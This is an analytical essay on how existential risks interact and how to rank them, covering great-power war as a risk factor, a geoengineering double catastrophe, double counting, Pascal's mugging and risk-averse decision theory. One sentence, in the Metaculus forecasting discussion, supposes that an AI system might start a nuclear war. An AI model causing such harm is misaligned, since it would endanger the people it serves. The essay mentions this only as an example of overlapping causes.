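One event can cause another. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) gives the example of climate change causing biodiversity loss. It also describes how a small group could start a nuclear war by detonating a stolen nuclear bomb in the United States or Russia and leading that country to believe the other had attacked.

An event can also leave people less able to cope with the next one. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a cyclone that destroys a region's electricity supply shortly before a deadly heatwave. The cyclone doesn't make the heatwave more likely, but more people die in it. This kind of link changes the later event's severity or non-recovery probability, but not the probability that it occurs.

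Two hazards may also share a cause. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives the example of Cold War tensions. The world's nuclear stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for years after it signed the 1972 treaty against them. Superpower rivalry drove both programmes, so scrapping the warheads would not necessarily have stopped the work on biological weapons.

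Finally, one event can make another less likely. Beckstead suggests, for example, that a disaster might serve as a warning or delay dangerous technologies. Nuclear weapons may have a similar effect, since they make war between the countries that own them less attractive, though far deadlier if it happens. One event can also make another milder. Baum and colleagues point out that a nuclear winter during a period of intense warming would leave average temperatures closer to normal.

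### Existential risk factors

An *existential risk factor* is a condition or event that raises the probability of existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. Ord took the idea from global health. Researchers in that field divide the world's ill health among diseases such as cancer, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking isn't a disease, so a list of diseases would omit it, but researchers can still measure its effect on the same scale as theirs.

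Ord asks the same kind of question about war between great powers, meaning countries with global interests and the military strength to defend them. He asks readers to estimate the total existential risk over the next century, and then how much lower their estimate would be if they learned that these countries would stay at peace for that time. His own estimate would fall by about a tenth. Since he puts the total at one in six, that is a reduction of 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* repeats his cautious wording, "more than a percentage point".

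Only AI, engineered pandemics and the two broad categories of other human-caused risk have higher figures in Ord's table than the one he gives for great-power war. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and all natural risks together come to about 0.3%, less than a fifth of his figure for great-power war. Ord concludes that someone choosing a career or a cause may do better to work on great-power war than on detecting asteroids.

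The figure is much larger than the 0.1% he gives nuclear war because a nuclear exchange is only one way a great-power war could do lasting harm. Even if peace removed that whole 0.1%, about 1.6 points would have to come from elsewhere. For example, if peace cut the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth each, that would account for 1.3 of those points.

In symbols, let X be an existential catastrophe and W a great-power war, both within the same period. The contribution of war is

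P(X) − P(X | no W) = P(W) × [P(X | W) − P(X | no W)].

A factor's contribution depends on how likely it is and how much difference it makes. If the chance of war is one in three, Ord's figure implies a total existential risk of 15% without war and 20% with it. If the chance of war is two in three, the same figure implies a risk of only 17.5% with war.

The probability of a great-power war is uncertain. 80,000 Hours counts about two such wars per century over the past 500 years. A constant chance of 2% a year would give an 80% chance of at least one in the next 80 years. The same rate would have given only a 20% chance of the peace since 1945, which is some evidence, though not very strong, that these wars have become rarer. 80,000 Hours estimates about a one in three chance of a great-power war before 2050.

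Ord's question is also ambiguous. Learning that no great-power war will happen would suggest that relations between those countries were going to be good, and good relations reduce other dangers. Some of the tenth might therefore come from good relations rather than from the absence of war. A policy that prevented war but left the countries just as hostile would then remove less than a tenth of the risk.

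### From war to existential catastrophe

Stephen Clare, who researched great-power conflict at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, broke the path from war to existential catastrophe into steps. He estimated about a 35% chance of a serious, direct war between great powers by 2100 and a 10% chance of one deadlier than the Second World War.

Tension can do damage without any fighting. It makes treaties harder to agree, encourages governments to take risks with new weapons, and makes accidents more dangerous. In October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. Soviet fighters set out to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The reconnaissance pilot turned back in time. Clare also sees possible benefits. Countries that don't cooperate are less likely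 to make the same mistake together, and they may invest more in defences. He was so unsure of the overall effect that he left tension without war out of his model.

If war does break out, it would have to be far worse than any before it to end humanity. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so a war that killed everyone would have to be more than 30 times as severe. Clare thinks a large nuclear exchange has perhaps a 5% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter. (Luisa Rodriguez had estimated 11% for an exchange between the United States and Russia, and he lowered this because the underlying science is controversial.) Nearly all the risk in his model comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet:

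| Step | Without a great-power war | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Countries develop powerful new weapons | over 50% | over 50% |
| They use the weapons | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

With 50% for the first step, multiplying down the columns gives 0.0025% to 2.25% without a war and 0.075% to 8.75% with one. War raises the risk at either end of the range, mainly because it makes the weapons' use likelier. But the higher figure for war is more than a hundred times the lower one. (Taking every low value together, or every high value, exaggerates the spread.)

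The aftermath of a war matters little in the model. Clare gives a 1% chance that a war leads to a worldwide totalitarian takeover and a 1% chance that such a takeover is secure enough to be permanent, so a war has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to permanent totalitarian rule. He gives about the same probability that a later disaster destroys a civilisation weakened by the war.

Clare estimates a total chance of 1–2% that great-power war leads to an existential catastrophe before 2100. This is close to Ord's 1.7 points, but Clare had read Ord's estimate, so the agreement is not independent support. Several academics he consulted disliked the model, saying it left out feedback, such as new weapons creating more tension. It also leaves out smaller states that develop their own dangerous weapons. Clare accepted both criticisms and expected some of his probabilities to change tenfold with more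 research. The 80,000 Hours profile gives a 0.05% to 2% chance of a catastrophe caused directly by war over the next century. At the bottom of that range, war would rank below nuclear war in Ord's table, unless its indirect effects were large.

### A double catastrophe

Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra worked through a case in which two hazards are much worse together than apart. Their subject is stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of geoengineering in which aircraft or other devices would spread fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might cost only a few billion dollars a year, which is far cheaper per degree than cutting emissions. The scenario goes like this:

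1. Warming becomes so damaging that governments begin the injections. Temperatures stabilise, but emissions continue and greenhouse gases keep building up.
2. The particles fall out of the atmosphere within about five years, so the injections have to continue. Everyone has a strong incentive to keep them going.
3. A pandemic or nuclear war destroys the ability to continue them.
4. The hidden warming arrives all at once, at around 2°C per decade, or ten times the rate when the paper appeared.
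5. The survivors now depend on local farming. The climate changes so fast that they don't know what to plant, and they may not have seeds for the crops that would grow. In the worst case, no crop remains suitable for a whole growing season.

Baum and colleagues use a scenario to describe what could plausibly happen, not what is likely. They can't rule out human extinction or give a probability for it, and the survivors might instead adapt and rebuild.

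They then ask when geoengineering would raise existential risk overall. They assume that it works while it lasts, that it removes nearly all the existential risk from climate change, and that it is unlikely to stop without a collapse. In a simplified version of their formula, k is the existential risk from climate change that geoengineering removes, c is the probability of a collapse large enough to stop it, and r is how much the sudden warming adds to the chance that humanity never recovers from that collapse. Geoengineering makes things worse if

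c × r > k.

With Ord's 0.1% for climate change and an invented 2% for the collapse, the two sides are equal when r is 5 percentage points. If climate change by itself carries a 1% existential risk, they are equal when r is 50 points. So the less someone thinks climate change threatens civilisation's survival, the weaker their case for geoengineering on this measure, even if it would spare billions of people from serious harm. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting geoengineering on these grounds could be hard to accept. They suggest that it might be right not to research the technology, so that future governments aren't tempted to use it.

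The third step is the weakest. If many countries could continue the injections, the collapse would have to disable all of them. By the paper's account, neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have been enough, because each left major industrial countries intact. Critics add that only a very specific disaster would make planes and balloons unusable for months and still leave a population to suffer the warming. According to *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, researchers still disagree about how serious and how manageable such a shock would be.

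Geoengineering itself may also change the chance of collapse. A cooler world might be stronger and better able to survive a pandemic, but countries that wanted a warmer climate might object, and the dispute could lead to a war that ends the injections. Listing "geoengineering" and "nuclear war" as separate entries would leave out both effects. Lowering emissions, spreading the equipment across many countries, and supporting communities that can feed themselves would help in almost any version of the scenario.

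### Vulnerability and exposure

The double catastrophe depends as much on how civilisation is organised as on what strikes it. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from the study of disasters:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard and the weakness meet. An earthquake is a risk to a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and its buildings can collapse. The formula shows three places to intervene, but it can't be used to calculate risk because there are no agreed units for vulnerability or exposure.

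Liu and colleagues argue that research on existential risk concentrates too much on hazards that could kill everyone by themselves. An existential catastrophe doesn't require such a hazard, because several lesser shocks might slowly bring down a fragile society. They call these outcomes "boring apocalypses".

They sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for regular food and water. Some result from failing to act, such as having no defence against asteroids. Others result from careless action, such as relying worldwide on a few uniform varieties of staple crops. People also maintain some on purpose. For example, the United States keeps its nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, which strengthens deterrence but raises the chance of an accidental war.

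A single technology can reduce some risks and worsen others. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which might help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic but could also help a totalitarian regime control its population. And if the surveillance revealed where a country hid its nuclear weapons, a rival might be tempted to strike first.

This approach can change a ranking because several hazards may depend on the same weakness. Suppose three hazards carry existential risks of 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.03%, and each could end civilisation only through a worldwide failure of food supplies. A measure that halves the chance of that failure under all three cuts the total risk by 0.09 percentage points. That is more than eliminating both the second and third hazards would achieve, yet "food supply" would not appear in a list of hazards. Liu and colleagues accept that the approach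 is of little use against hazards so large that no preparation would help, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that the field has neglected this kind of analysis. By their count in May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had a combined 1,046 citations, and the paper by Liu and colleagues had 24. These counts show what researchers were reading, although the older papers had also had many more years to collect citations.

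### Climate change as a contributor

Indirect effects may matter most for climate change. Kemp and colleagues think researchers should study how it could lead to a global catastrophe, which they define as the loss of 25% of the world's population and severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They give four reasons for concern. Changes in climate played a part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies and in the five great mass extinctions. Warming could trigger other disasters, such as wars and outbreaks of disease. It could also strain food, water and economies at the same time until they fail together, as parts of the financial system did in 2007–08. And it could leave humanity unable to recover from a separate disaster such as a nuclear war.

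They call the last of these *latent risk*, a risk that stays dormant until times are bad. A poor harvest, for example, is manageable while countries can trade but might be fatal after a nuclear war.

In the four main maize-growing regions, the chance of losing more than a tenth of production in a given year rises from 7% with 2°C of warming to 86% with 4°C. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by around 2070, compared with 30 million now. Many of those places are in politically fragile states. Kemp and colleagues also map nuclear-armed capitals and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, but describe these comparisons as rough proxies. Their paper doesn't estimate how often heat and hunger would lead to war, or how often war would lead to collapse.

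Even a small indirect effect could matter for a ranking. Ord gives climate change a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If unchecked warming also increased every other risk in his table by 1% of its present size, it would add about 0.17 percentage points, more than its direct effect. An increase of 0.1% would add only 0.017 points, about a sixth of the direct effect. The disagreement is therefore about how much warming increases other risks, which nobody has measured.

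### Chains that are easy to imagine

Anyone can invent a story in which almost any problem leads indirectly to the end of civilisation, and the story will sound plausible if each step does. But if a story has five steps, and each has a 30% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is 0.3^5, or about 1 in 400.

John Halstead, who has written a very long report on climate change, is sceptical of large indirect effects. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a talk that disagrees with him, reports that he thinks climate change poses no direct existential risk and adds little to the hazards that do pose one. When the speaker asked him about cascades, Halstead said he didn't think they were worth investigating. The talk also cites Ord's argument in *The Precipice* that a single risk is more likely to destroy humanity than two or more striking together.

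The speaker replies that the line between direct and indirect risks is often arbitrary. In one scenario, a deadly pandemic spreads through international trade, governments restrict transport to slow it, and the restrictions combine with climate change to cause famines. The pandemic and famines together end civilisation, though neither would have done so alone. A list with one row per hazard has no obvious place for this outcome.

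The 1 in 400 is the chance of only one particular story, and there may be many. A hundred independent stories with that probability would have a 22% chance of producing at least one catastrophe. But real stories are far from independent, since many share steps such as a nuclear war or a collapse of trade. If a shared step doesn't happen, none of the stories that depend on it can happen. So we can't tell whether the total risk is large or small from the small probability of each story or the large number of stories.

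The critics of simple lists haven't solved this problem. The talk concedes that one popular alternative, keeping the planet within safe boundaries, is vague about how crossing them would cause a collapse and offers little help in choosing between priorities. Ord's question is about the total difference a factor makes, so answering it doesn't require listing every scenario. The answer is still a judgement, but people can compare it with their judgements about other hazards. Where a link matters enough to change a ranking, the next step is to estimate the risk with and without it.

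### What hazard C contributes

In the invented example, C has a 20% chance of happening this century. If C happens, B has a probability of 30% and A has a probability of 0.6%. If it doesn't, B has a probability of 5% and A has a probability of 0.1%. These figures agree with the overall probabilities in the earlier tables, which are 10% for B (20% × 30% + 80% × 5%) and 0.2% for A (20% × 0.6% + 80% × 0.1%).

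As before, B has a 1% chance of being permanent, so its existential risk is a hundredth of its probability. (The figures below ignore the tiny chance that A and a permanent B both happen.)

| | If C happens | If C doesn't happen | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from A | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Existential risk from B | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Total | 0.9% | 0.15% | 0.3% |

If the links are causal, preventing C would cut the total from 0.3% to 0.15%. C therefore contributes 0.15 percentage points, half of the existential risk in the example, even though its direct existential risk is zero. Preventing B would remove only 0.1 points. The new order is A, C, B.

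C also moves from last to second in the ranking by expected deaths. Preventing it would save 1.6 million lives directly. It would save another 40 million by lowering B's probability by 5 points, and 8 million by lowering A's by 0.1 points. The total is about 50 million, compared with 80 million for preventing B and 16 million for preventing A.

All this depends on C causing the increase. If international tension made all three hazards more likely, C's occurrence would be a sign of danger, and preventing it might achieve very little. If tension explains the whole difference, preventing C would remove no existential risk. If half of the difference is causal, C contributes 0.075 points and drops below B. C ranks above B only if more than two-thirds of the difference is causal.

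In these figures, C only makes A and B more likely, but it might also weaken people's ability to recover. Suppose the probability of not recovering from B were 2% after C and 1% otherwise. The total would then be 0.36%. Preventing C would remove 0.21 percentage points and preventing A would remove 0.2, so C would rank first.

### Why the contributions exceed the total

In the original version, A contributes 0.2 percentage points, B contributes 0.1 and C contributes 0.15. These contributions add up to 0.45 points, but the total existential risk is 0.3%, so they are not shares of the total.

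The reason is that some catastrophes have more than one cause. If a car crash needed both an icy road and worn tyres, either clearing the ice or changing the tyres would have prevented it, so crediting each with preventing the whole crash counts one crash twice. Similarly, C works entirely through A and B, so its 0.15 points are already part of theirs.

The four ways for the example to end in an existential catastrophe make this easier to see:

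| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| C happens, then A | 0.12% |
| C happens, then a permanent B | 0.06% |
| A without C | 0.08% |
| A permanent B without C | 0.04% |
| Total | 0.30% |

C is present in 0.18 points of the total, or 60% of existential catastrophes. But preventing C removes only 50%, because in some of those cases A or B would have happened anyway. Someone ranking risks carelessly could easily confuse the share of catastrophes in which C is present with the share for which C is responsible.

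Forecasts on Metaculus may show the same kind of overlap. For each possible cause of a global catastrophe, the site asks how likely that cause is to be responsible if a catastrophe occurs. It defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years. One user noticed that the answers added up to 150% and suggested that AI overlapped with nuclear war and with engineered diseases. For instance, an AI system might start a nuclear war, and forecasters could count the result under both causes.

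Overlap would have to be very common to explain the whole excess. If every catastrophe had either one or two of the listed causes, a sum of 150% would mean that half of them had two. The excess may also arise because different people answered each question, and no rule made their answers add up to 100%. Forecasters may give too much probability to whichever cause they are asked about, especially an unlikely one, and they may disagree about what "due to" means when one event leads to another. The 2022 tournament's extinction forecasts had the opposite problem, with separate hazards adding up to less than half of the total. An odd sum is therefore a reason to examine the questions, but it doesn't measure how much the hazards interact. A better test would be to ask how likely AI and nuclear weapons are to *both* be causes.

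### Avoiding double counting

A ranking can include indirect effects without counting any catastrophe twice. The procedure below uses the scenarios for A, B and C but also works for longer lists.

1. Write the scenarios so that no two describe the same catastrophe. "C happens, then A" and "A without C" are separate, while "A happens" and "C happens" overlap.
2. Assign each scenario to one hazard by a fixed rule. For example, it could go to the last event from which humanity failed to recover. Under that rule, A gets 0.2%, B gets 0.1% and C gets nothing. These figures add up to the total.
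3. For each risk factor, estimate the probability of every hazard with it and without it. Check that the weighted average matches the overall probability. If it doesn't, at least one estimate has to change.
4. Ask how much of the difference the factor causes and how much comes from something else that drives both. Include any links that lower a risk, which are easy to forget when looking for dangers.
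5. List how much existential risk would disappear without each hazard or factor in a separate column, and don't add up that column.
6. To find the effect of preventing two things at once, go back to the scenarios. Preventing both A and C leaves only B without C, which now has an existential risk of 0.05%. The reduction is 0.25 points. Adding their separate contributions would give 0.35, more than the total risk.

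One way to get shares that add up to 100% is to imagine removing A, B and C one after another, in each of the six possible orders, and to average how much each removal lowers the risk. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*. It is 0.15 points for A, 0.075 for B and 0.075 for C, for a total of 0.3. These shares divide responsibility fairly, but they are a poor guide to action, because preventing C alone would remove 0.15 points, twice its share.

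Ord's estimate for great-power war belongs in the separate column too. Adding it to his table as another hazard would raise the total from 16.7% to 18.3%, even though his figures for AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and the rest already include the danger from war.

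## Deciding whether to multiply probability by severity

The last step in scoring hazards has been to multiply probability by severity, however carefully someone counts the links between them. This works well for hazards A, B and C, but when probabilities are very small and losses are very large, it can lead to choices that almost nobody would make.

### What multiplying gets right

Expected loss multiplies a hazard's probability by its severity. Ranking by severity alone would put the worst scenario first, however unlikely it was, and the common cold would rank above nuclear war if only probability counted. Expected loss also gives every life equal weight, so halving a hazard's probability counts as much as halving its death toll.

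The standard argument for multiplying probability by severity is that it gives better results in the long run. Suppose a government must repeatedly choose between saving 5 lives for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves 10 lives on average. Over 1,000 independent choices, always choosing the certain option would save exactly 5,000 lives. Always gambling would save 10,000 on average, with a 93% chance of saving more than the certain option.

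Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, discusses the philosopher Bradley Monton's objection to multiplying probability by severity, which is that people live only once and may not have time for good and bad outcomes to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many people, so the policy can still lead to better results overall. This is a good answer for floods and factory accidents but a weaker one for extinction, because no later success can make up for losing humanity's only future.

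### Pascal's mugging

The best-known problem for expected value is *Pascal's mugging*, which Bostrom described in a 2009 paper of the same name. It is named after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any worldly reward. In a version with round numbers, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion lives in return. If the man thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that this is true, the expected gain is 1,000 lives, so he should apparently hand over the wallet. If he lowers his estimate to 1 in 10^20, the stranger can promise 10^23 lives, which keeps the expected gain at 1,000.

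One reply is that bigger promises are harder to believe. If every tenfold increase in the promise makes it at least ten times less likely to be true, the stranger gains nothing by raising his offer. That may deal with swindlers, but the same problem can arise without one. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria, or use it to fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many happy lives to exist. Even if the chance of success is 1 in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value.

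The same thing can happen in a ranking of hazards. If extinction would prevent 10^17 future lives, as in one of Kent's calculations, a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction has an expected loss of a billion lives and would rank above a disaster that was certain to kill 100 million people but leave no lasting damage.

This problem arises when a ranking includes both existential catastrophes and lesser disasters, or when somebody claims that one hazard would destroy a far larger future than the others. Among existential hazards of equal severity, the more probable one always ranks higher, so a one in a billion chance of extinction can't outrank hazard A's 0.2% if both would destroy the same future.

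### Ignoring small probabilities

The obvious remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The philosopher Nick Smith argues that people can't work out exact probabilities for everything, so any reasonable rule must let them treat a small enough probability as zero. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore anything below 1 in a million, they may also ignore anything below 2 in a million, then 3 in a million, and eventually everything. He thinks it would be arbitrary to stop after the first step.

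A worse difficulty, the *partition problem*, is that the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the threshold is 0.05%, hazard A counts because its probability is 0.2%. But if A is an engineered pandemic and someone lists ten possible pathogens separately, each with a 0.02% chance of killing everyone, every entry falls below the threshold. The hazard with the highest direct existential risk then drops off the list, even though the danger hasn't changed.

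Dividing a risk into shorter periods has the same effect. A 0.2% risk over a century is about 0.002% a year, so a planner who looked only one year ahead would ignore A every year until it happened.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by applying the threshold to the chance of an outcome *at least as bad* as a given one. They call this *tail discounting*. All ten pathogens kill everyone, so the chance of an outcome that bad is 0.2% however many entries the list has. (In the exact version, the worst 0.05% of possibilities still drops out, so A counts as about 0.15%.)

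The repaired rule still behaves strangely near the threshold. A programme that cut A's risk from 0.2% to 0.05% would get full credit, while one that cut it from 0.05% to zero would get none, except as a tie-breaker. Beckstead and Thomas give a more extreme case, in which creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differed by only a few trillionths of a percent.

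### Why every rule has a cost

Thresholds are only one way to avoid being mugged, and Beckstead and Thomas prove that the alternatives also have serious drawbacks. They imagine somebody on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but has a 99.9% chance of working. The next swap offers 100 years, with 99.9% of the previous ticket's chance of working. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by 0.1%, so each looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

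Any theory of how to value such tickets must have at least one of these features:

- It is *timid*: at some point it rejects a trade, however much larger the reward and however small the drop in probability.
- It is *reckless*: it favours giving up a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something good enough.
- It is *non-transitive*: each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

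Beckstead and Thomas set aside the non-transitive option. It would be awkward for a ranking in any case, because A could rank above B, and B above C, without A ranking above C.

The usual way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good things can get. Beckstead and Thomas object that the value of what people do here would then depend on what has happened elsewhere. If enough good things had happened long ago in distant galaxies, the universe might already be close to the limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would achieve almost nothing. Wilkinson similarly objects that someone choosing between two charities today might need to study how the ancient Egyptians lived to tell which charity was better.

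A limit on goodness can also produce extreme caution. Suppose 10^10 extra years of happy life is close to the most that extra years can be worth, and a fair coin decides between those years and an hour of misery. Raising the prize to 10^80 years would not be worth adding one second of misery to the losing outcome. Limits on badness are even harder to defend, since another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when many have come before it.

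Reckless theories have trouble with the *St Petersburg gamble*, which gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any prize it could give, and whatever the player won, they would want to trade it for another play.

Recklessness also leads, on weak assumptions, to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession, in which any chance of an infinite reward beats any finite reward. Ranking risks by expected loss would then fail to distinguish a 10% chance of an infinite loss from a one in a billion chance, because both expected losses are infinite.

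Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls *fanaticism*, as the least bad option. His defence doesn't assume that expected value is the right rule. Besides the Egyptian example and a sequence of trades like the devil's, he relies on the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every possible gain in both is doubled or multiplied by a thousand. He shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or let tiny differences in probability outweigh enormous differences in value, as happened near the threshold.

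He also doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. These findings are good reasons not to ignore a 1% risk, or hazard A's 0.2%, but weaker reasons to trust a calculation that depends on a probability of 1 in 10^100, which nobody could estimate to within many factors of ten.

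Another response is to stop using the theory when it gives absurd answers. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post replying to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people can sometimes set formal decision theory aside without being irrational, and that humans have managed without it for almost all their history. This is a sensible way to handle Pascal's mugging, but anyone ranking existential risks still has to decide at what point to stop relying on the calculations.

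A workable compromise is to multiply probability by severity for hazards whose probabilities people can estimate at least roughly, and to list very unlikely hazards separately, showing the probability and severity of each. The probability cut-off is still arbitrary, but readers can see what it excludes. Analysts should also group similar hazards before applying the cut-off, so that no one can exclude a risk by splitting it into less likely parts.

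### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Another reason many people would reject expected loss is that it ignores how much they dislike risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected number, 50, but choosing the first seems perfectly rational.

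The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows for this. For a gamble with two outcomes, it gives

risk-weighted value = worst outcome + R(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and R is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person has an R that reduces the weight of good outcomes, such as R(p) = p^1.5. For Sheila, R(50%) is then about 35%, so the gamble is worth 0 + 0.35 × 100, or about 35 birds. She would choose 49 for certain. (An exponent just above 1.03 would be enough for that.)

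Risk aversion of this kind makes little difference to how hazards A and B compare. We can measure outcomes by the number of people who survive the century and consider each hazard separately. With A, there is a 99.8% chance that all 8 billion survive, and R(99.8%) is about 99.7%, so A's loss rises from 16 million to 24 million deaths. The same calculation raises B's loss from 80 million to 117 million. Both losses grow by roughly half, and B still ranks first. A would overtake B only if the exponent were above 52, which is far beyond any normal degree of caution.

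By contrast, a strong enough aversion to large death tolls can put A first in the ranking. People who say they are risk-averse should therefore explain whether they mean that large losses are disproportionately bad or that bad possibilities deserve more weight than their probabilities.

### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew combines Buchak's theory with the view that the future's value is its total happiness minus its total suffering. He considers four possible futures. The unit of value is a year of extraordinary happiness for one person. Both long futures have a population of 10 billion for a billion years. The last column gives the weight of each future when the exponent is 1.5.

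| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 15 in 100 million |

In Pettigrew's example, a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, so preventing extinction has a large expected benefit when outcomes are weighted by probability. A donation that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 adds about a billion units of expected value. With risk-averse weights, the long miserable future counts about five times as much as the long happy one. The future as a whole is then worth less than extinction, which implies that a donor should pay to bring about a peaceful end to humanity.

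Hazards that could lead to a long and miserable future would then move to the top of a ranking of existential risks, and a painless extinction would no longer count as a loss.

Pettigrew reports that the result holds for any probability of extinction and for a wide range of effects from the donation. It depends much more on the assumptions about the two extreme futures. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than 2.5 times as good, someone with an exponent of 1.5 should work to prevent extinction, although this would not follow for an exponent of 1.6. Someone with an exponent of 1.5 should also work to prevent extinction if the long miserable future had a probability of 1 in 30 million instead of 1 in 10 million, and nobody can tell these two probabilities apart.

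So far the argument applies only to people who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the example of a climber who leads seven others on one rope. The next stretch is dangerous, and a fall would injure them all. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and the other five would take the risk. He thinks the leader should turn back, because decisions that could harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even someone who doesn't mind risk should apparently choose cautiously on their behalf.

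Pettigrew doesn't endorse extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the view of value he started from, and he says he doesn't know what to conclude himself.

### Whether caution can be on behalf of future people

Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to the extension. If the aim is to respect other people's attitudes to risk, it matters whether one adds up welfare before or after allowing for risk. In his example, Afryea and Beom-seok can either have a welfare of 5 each or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both are risk-averse, with R(p) = p².

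If one adds first, the total is 10 without the coin toss and 11 with it, whichever way the coin lands. There is no risk to the total, so the coin toss is better.

Now suppose we adjust for each person's caution before adding up the values. A 50% chance of 11 is worth only 0.25 × 11, or 2.75, to each person. The coin toss then totals 5.5, compared with 10 for leaving things alone, and both people would rather not toss.

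Someone who wants to respect Afryea and Beom-seok should take the second approach, since it follows what each of them would choose. But Pettigrew adds up people's welfare first, then applies a shared attitude to risk to the total. Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes can't justify a method that may override what all of them want. Pettigrew also can't easily switch methods, because his argument addresses people who care only about how good the outcome is, and allowing for each person's caution first can mean choosing an option that is certain to produce less total welfare.

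Future people create a further difficulty, because different choices lead to different people being born. Mogensen argues that a person has no level of welfare in a world where they never exist, so we can't calculate what a gamble that includes such a world is worth to them. One could calculate each person's share only within the populations that include them. He shows that this method can lower a gamble's score merely because one possible outcome contains an extra person with a life worth living. In his example, the score falls from 6.67 to 4.55.

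This is a strong objection to telling everyone to be cautious for the sake of future generations, but it doesn't answer Pettigrew's argument about people who apply their own risk aversion to moral choices. These people can still avoid his conclusion by disputing the values and probabilities in the table, or by denying that a person's risk aversion should affect what is morally right.

### When high risk makes the future worth less

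*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) shows that reducing danger isn't always more valuable in a more dangerous world. This is a problem for people who accept expected value without reservation.

His basic model, which he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives every century of human existence the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The chance of surviving n centuries is then (1 − r)^n, so the expected value of the future is

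v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

To see why, let S be the sum in brackets. The first term is 1 − r, and each later term is the previous one multiplied by 1 − r, so S = (1 − r)(1 + S), which gives S = (1 − r)/r. The future is therefore worth 4v if the risk is 20% a century and 999v if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is

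f × r × v/r = f × v.

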